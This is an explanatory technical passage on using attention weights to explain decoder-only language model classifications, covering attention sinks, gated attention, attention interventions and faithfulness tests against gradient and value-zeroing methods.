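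The last token is often not part of the text being classified. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, told the models to reply only with "Positive" or "Negative" and then gave them the review. For Llama, an open model from Meta, they also added the markers that open the assistant's turn, because without them the model might not answer in the right format. The attention row to read is then the last marker's, and some of its weight goes to the instruction and the other markers. Because the markers come after the review, their vectors can contain information about all of it, so weight on them doesn't show which word mattered.

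The one-way flow also changes what a word's score represents. The vector at "not" can include information from "dull" in BERT but not in a decoder. The decoder's vectors at "dull" and "film" can still include information from "not", so the meaning of a phrase builds up at its later words, and a high score for "film" may reflect the whole phrase.

Column-based scores carry over badly, because more positions can attend to early tokens than to late ones. If each of four tokens attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, the first token's column averages 0.52 and the last token's averages 0.06.

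If the answer has several tokens, there are several rows, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues average them. Some models write out their reasoning before giving a label. Most of the weight in the last row may then be on the reasoning, so a heat map of the review would leave out much of the review's influence.

### Getting the weights out

Large language models have many more attention heads than BERT-base, which has 144. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 has 1,024 heads in its version with 8 billion parameters and 16,128 in the one with 405 billion. Averaging over all of them gives each head almost no influence on the result.

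Fast attention code such as FlashAttention never stores the full attention matrix. In a model with 1,024 attention heads, the full matrices for a 10,000-token prompt would hold about 100 billion numbers. But one row per head is only about 10 million numbers, and a user can recompute those rows from the vectors that enter each layer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that their method took less than half as long as one run of the model, even when it had to recompute the attention weights.

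Closed models are a harder problem because their users cannot see the internal calculations. Gradient methods also need access to these calculations, so Huang and Chan's own method, which combines attention with gradients, works only on open models. Users of a closed model can still delete words from the input and compare the model's answers before and after.

Some open models have replaced softmax attention in most of their layers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) has 93 layers. Its model card lists 69 with Kimi Delta Attention, which updates a fixed-size summary token by token and produces no softmax weights. The other 24 keep a form of ordinary attention. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* place these at every fourth layer and at layer 93, so a last-layer heat map is still possible, but an average over layers would leave out about three quarters of them.

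### The first-token sink

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that language models depend heavily on their first tokens. To save memory when processing very long texts, they kept the keys and values of only the most recent tokens, but predictions became much worse as soon as the first tokens dropped out. They measured this by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens, compared with 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

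In Llama-2-7B, nearly all heads beyond the first two layers gave the first token a lot of weight. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks. They replaced the first four tokens with line breaks to test whether the tokens' meaning mattered. Perplexity was still only 5.60, so the tokens mattered for their position rather than their meaning.

Heavy attention to the first token, called an attention sink, has been explained much like heavy attention to [SEP] in BERT, as a place for a head to put weight it does not need. The first token is convenient because every later position can attend to it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports this explanation with its finding that the first token has unusually small value vectors, so a large weight on it adds little to a head's output.

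Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also keep the vectors at different positions from becoming too similar. If so, sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, because these models mix the vectors more. Small models they trained on 128-token stretches had almost no sink, while those trained on longer stretches had strong ones. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that gave the first token at least 0.8 of their weight rose from 46% in the smallest version to 78% in the largest.

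They also changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best". The effect of the change spread much further through the model when they removed the token that marks the beginning of the text. This evidence is weaker, because removing that token can damage a model in other ways. In one of their small models, removing it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that in Llama-2-7B the sink appears suddenly around layer 2, where the length of the first token's vector also increases sharply. The paper suggests that the long vector triggers the sink, though the timing alone does not prove it.

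Researchers disagree about whether a sink is an empty position or a place where models store information for later use (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*). *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work reporting that, in models that combine images and text, the sink holds global information and affects the output.

Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, attention never brings information from other tokens to the first one. The first token's vector is therefore the same whichever review follows, and a heat map can leave that token out without losing any evidence from the review. But the attention weight the first token receives does depend on the review, and that weight partly determines how much the other tokens can add.

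### What the sink does to an average

Suppose a language model with two attention heads in its last layer receives an instruction followed by "not a dull film". The table gives invented attention weights from the last token's row.

| | First token | Instruction and markers | not | a | dull | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Head 2 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.080 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.020 |
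| Mean | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.043 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Mean without first token, renormalised | – | 0.50 | 0.213 | 0.038 | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| Mean, words only, renormalised | – | – | 0.425 | 0.075 | 0.350 | 0.150 |

The first token, the attention sink, has almost 19 times the score of "not", so all four words would look nearly white on the heat map. Excluding the sink and the instruction makes the words' scores ten times as high, and the map looks normal.

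The new map is based on only a tenth of the original weight, so small shifts in attention can change it a lot. If both heads moved 0.02 of their weight from the first token to "film", the first token's weight would fall only from 0.80 to 0.78, but the score of "film" would nearly double, from 0.15 to 0.29, and equal that of "dull".

The order of renormalising and averaging also matters more. Renormalising the word weights within each head first gives head 1 as much influence as head 2 and makes "dull" the top word, with a score of 0.41 against 0.31 for "not".

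### Models with a weaker sink

One remedy is to let a head's weights sum to less than 1. Xiao and colleagues tested a softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator, which has the same effect as adding a token whose key and value are zero. This helped only partly, because their small model still needed some of the initial tokens. They had more success with a learned token at the start of every training text, which keeps the sink in a known place.

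Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, computed from the vector at the current position. A head can then contribute almost nothing without putting its attention on a sink such as the first token. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. Rizwan and colleagues did not see the same effect in models of about one million parameters, so it may depend on scale. Kimi K3 also uses gates in its 24 layers of ordinary attention.

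Gates make the raw map easier to read but can also make it misleading in a new way. If a head gives "dull" a weight of 0.60 and its gate is 0.01, "dull" contributes almost nothing through that head, yet the full 0.60 still goes into the average. In a gated model, users should therefore multiply the weights by the gates before averaging, although this is only approximate if the gate has a separate value for each entry of the head's output.

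### Moving attention on purpose

If high attention to a word makes it influential, increasing that attention should change what the model does. The 2019 experiments tested this kind of claim mainly on recurrent classifiers. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, July 2026) tested it on the language models GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2.

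The researchers suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation help models carry information across a sentence. They added a constant to these tokens' matching scores in every head and layer, expecting this to help the models use distant context better. The largest constant, 2, multiplies a token's term in the softmax by 7.4 before normalisation. It raised the mean attention weight on these tokens by 16% in OPT and 24% in the smaller Llama.

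| Model | Effect on the use of context |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 points worse at long ones, about zero overall |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Up to 5 points worse, based on only two runs |

Behaviour did not change as predicted. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a computation that happens elsewhere, and that these tokens matter through the information in their vectors. But they confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions back, and many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90. They also changed all heads at once, which could hide opposite effects in different heads. The experiment tested function words in next-word prediction, so extra attention to "dull" might still change a sentiment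 label.

A second experiment supports Dangal and Shakya's conclusion less than they suggest. The models had to pick the right name from four, and at a distance of 80 tokens OPT succeeded in 84.0% of trials and the smaller Llama in 58.5%. Llama's attention fades faster with distance, so its lower score is what we would expect if fading attention were linked to poor retrieval, yet they say the result contradicts such a link. Stronger evidence against the link is that both models did better at 80 tokens than at 10, although their attention was much weaker at 80. Even this evidence is uncertain, because the spacing between the facts changed along with the distance.

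### Tests on classifications

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 test attention scores as explanations of the labels that large language models assign. In the most direct one, Huang and Chan used last-layer attention to explain decisions by Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on film reviews (IMDb), sentences about films (SST-2) and yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ).

The deletion test removed tokens in steps of 5%, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how often the label changed. The insertion test added tokens in the same order and measured how often the label still differed from the original. The table gives the results for Llama, with deletion first (higher is better) and insertion second (lower is better). Value zeroing measures the effect of setting a token's value vectors to zero.

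| | IMDb | SST-2 | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.177 / 0.172 | 0.287 / 0.258 | 0.229 / 0.209 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.257 / 0.085 | 0.331 / 0.182 | 0.239 / 0.189 |
| Gradient × input | 0.193 / 0.129 | 0.306 / 0.202 | 0.296 / 0.101 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.169 / 0.128 | 0.282 / 0.217 | 0.285 / 0.114 |
| Value zeroing | 0.262 / 0.083 | 0.346 / 0.175 | 0.249 / 0.190 |

Attention did better than both gradient methods on the two sentiment tasks and almost as well as value zeroing. On BoolQ, it was barely better than random scores and clearly worse than gradients. The pattern was the same for Mistral. In the work on recurrent networks, by contrast, attention seemed more useful for tasks with two texts than for sentiment.

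A deletion test can also make attention weights look like better importance scores than they are if it treats the sink as an ordinary token. The weights rank the first token highest, and deleting it may disrupt the model whatever the review contains. The test should therefore leave that token in place.

Huang and Chan's main tests are gentler. They set token embeddings to zero at random, with probabilities based on the scores and adjusted so that every method keeps the same expected share of tokens. When the tests kept mainly high-scoring tokens, attention beat random scores on all three tasks in both models. When they removed mainly high-scoring tokens, attention did worse than random scores on SST-2 in both models. But random scores also beat nearly every other method there, so the removal test may be unreliable for short sentences. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, attention beat random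 scores on both sentiment tasks in both tests.

Attention's speed advantage is smaller than with BERT. Scoring an IMDb review with attention took 0.31 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.63 for gradient × input, 6.45 for integrated gradients and 45.2 for value zeroing.

Results also depend on the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues studied answers to questions and summaries rather than labels, and averaged attention over all heads and layers. The average did poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft. When this model answered a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game, the average was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token, although one head picked out the distances of the field goals. Learned weights for the heads corrected this and worked on new kinds of text without retraining. Learning them takes about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the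 model, but is only needed once per model.
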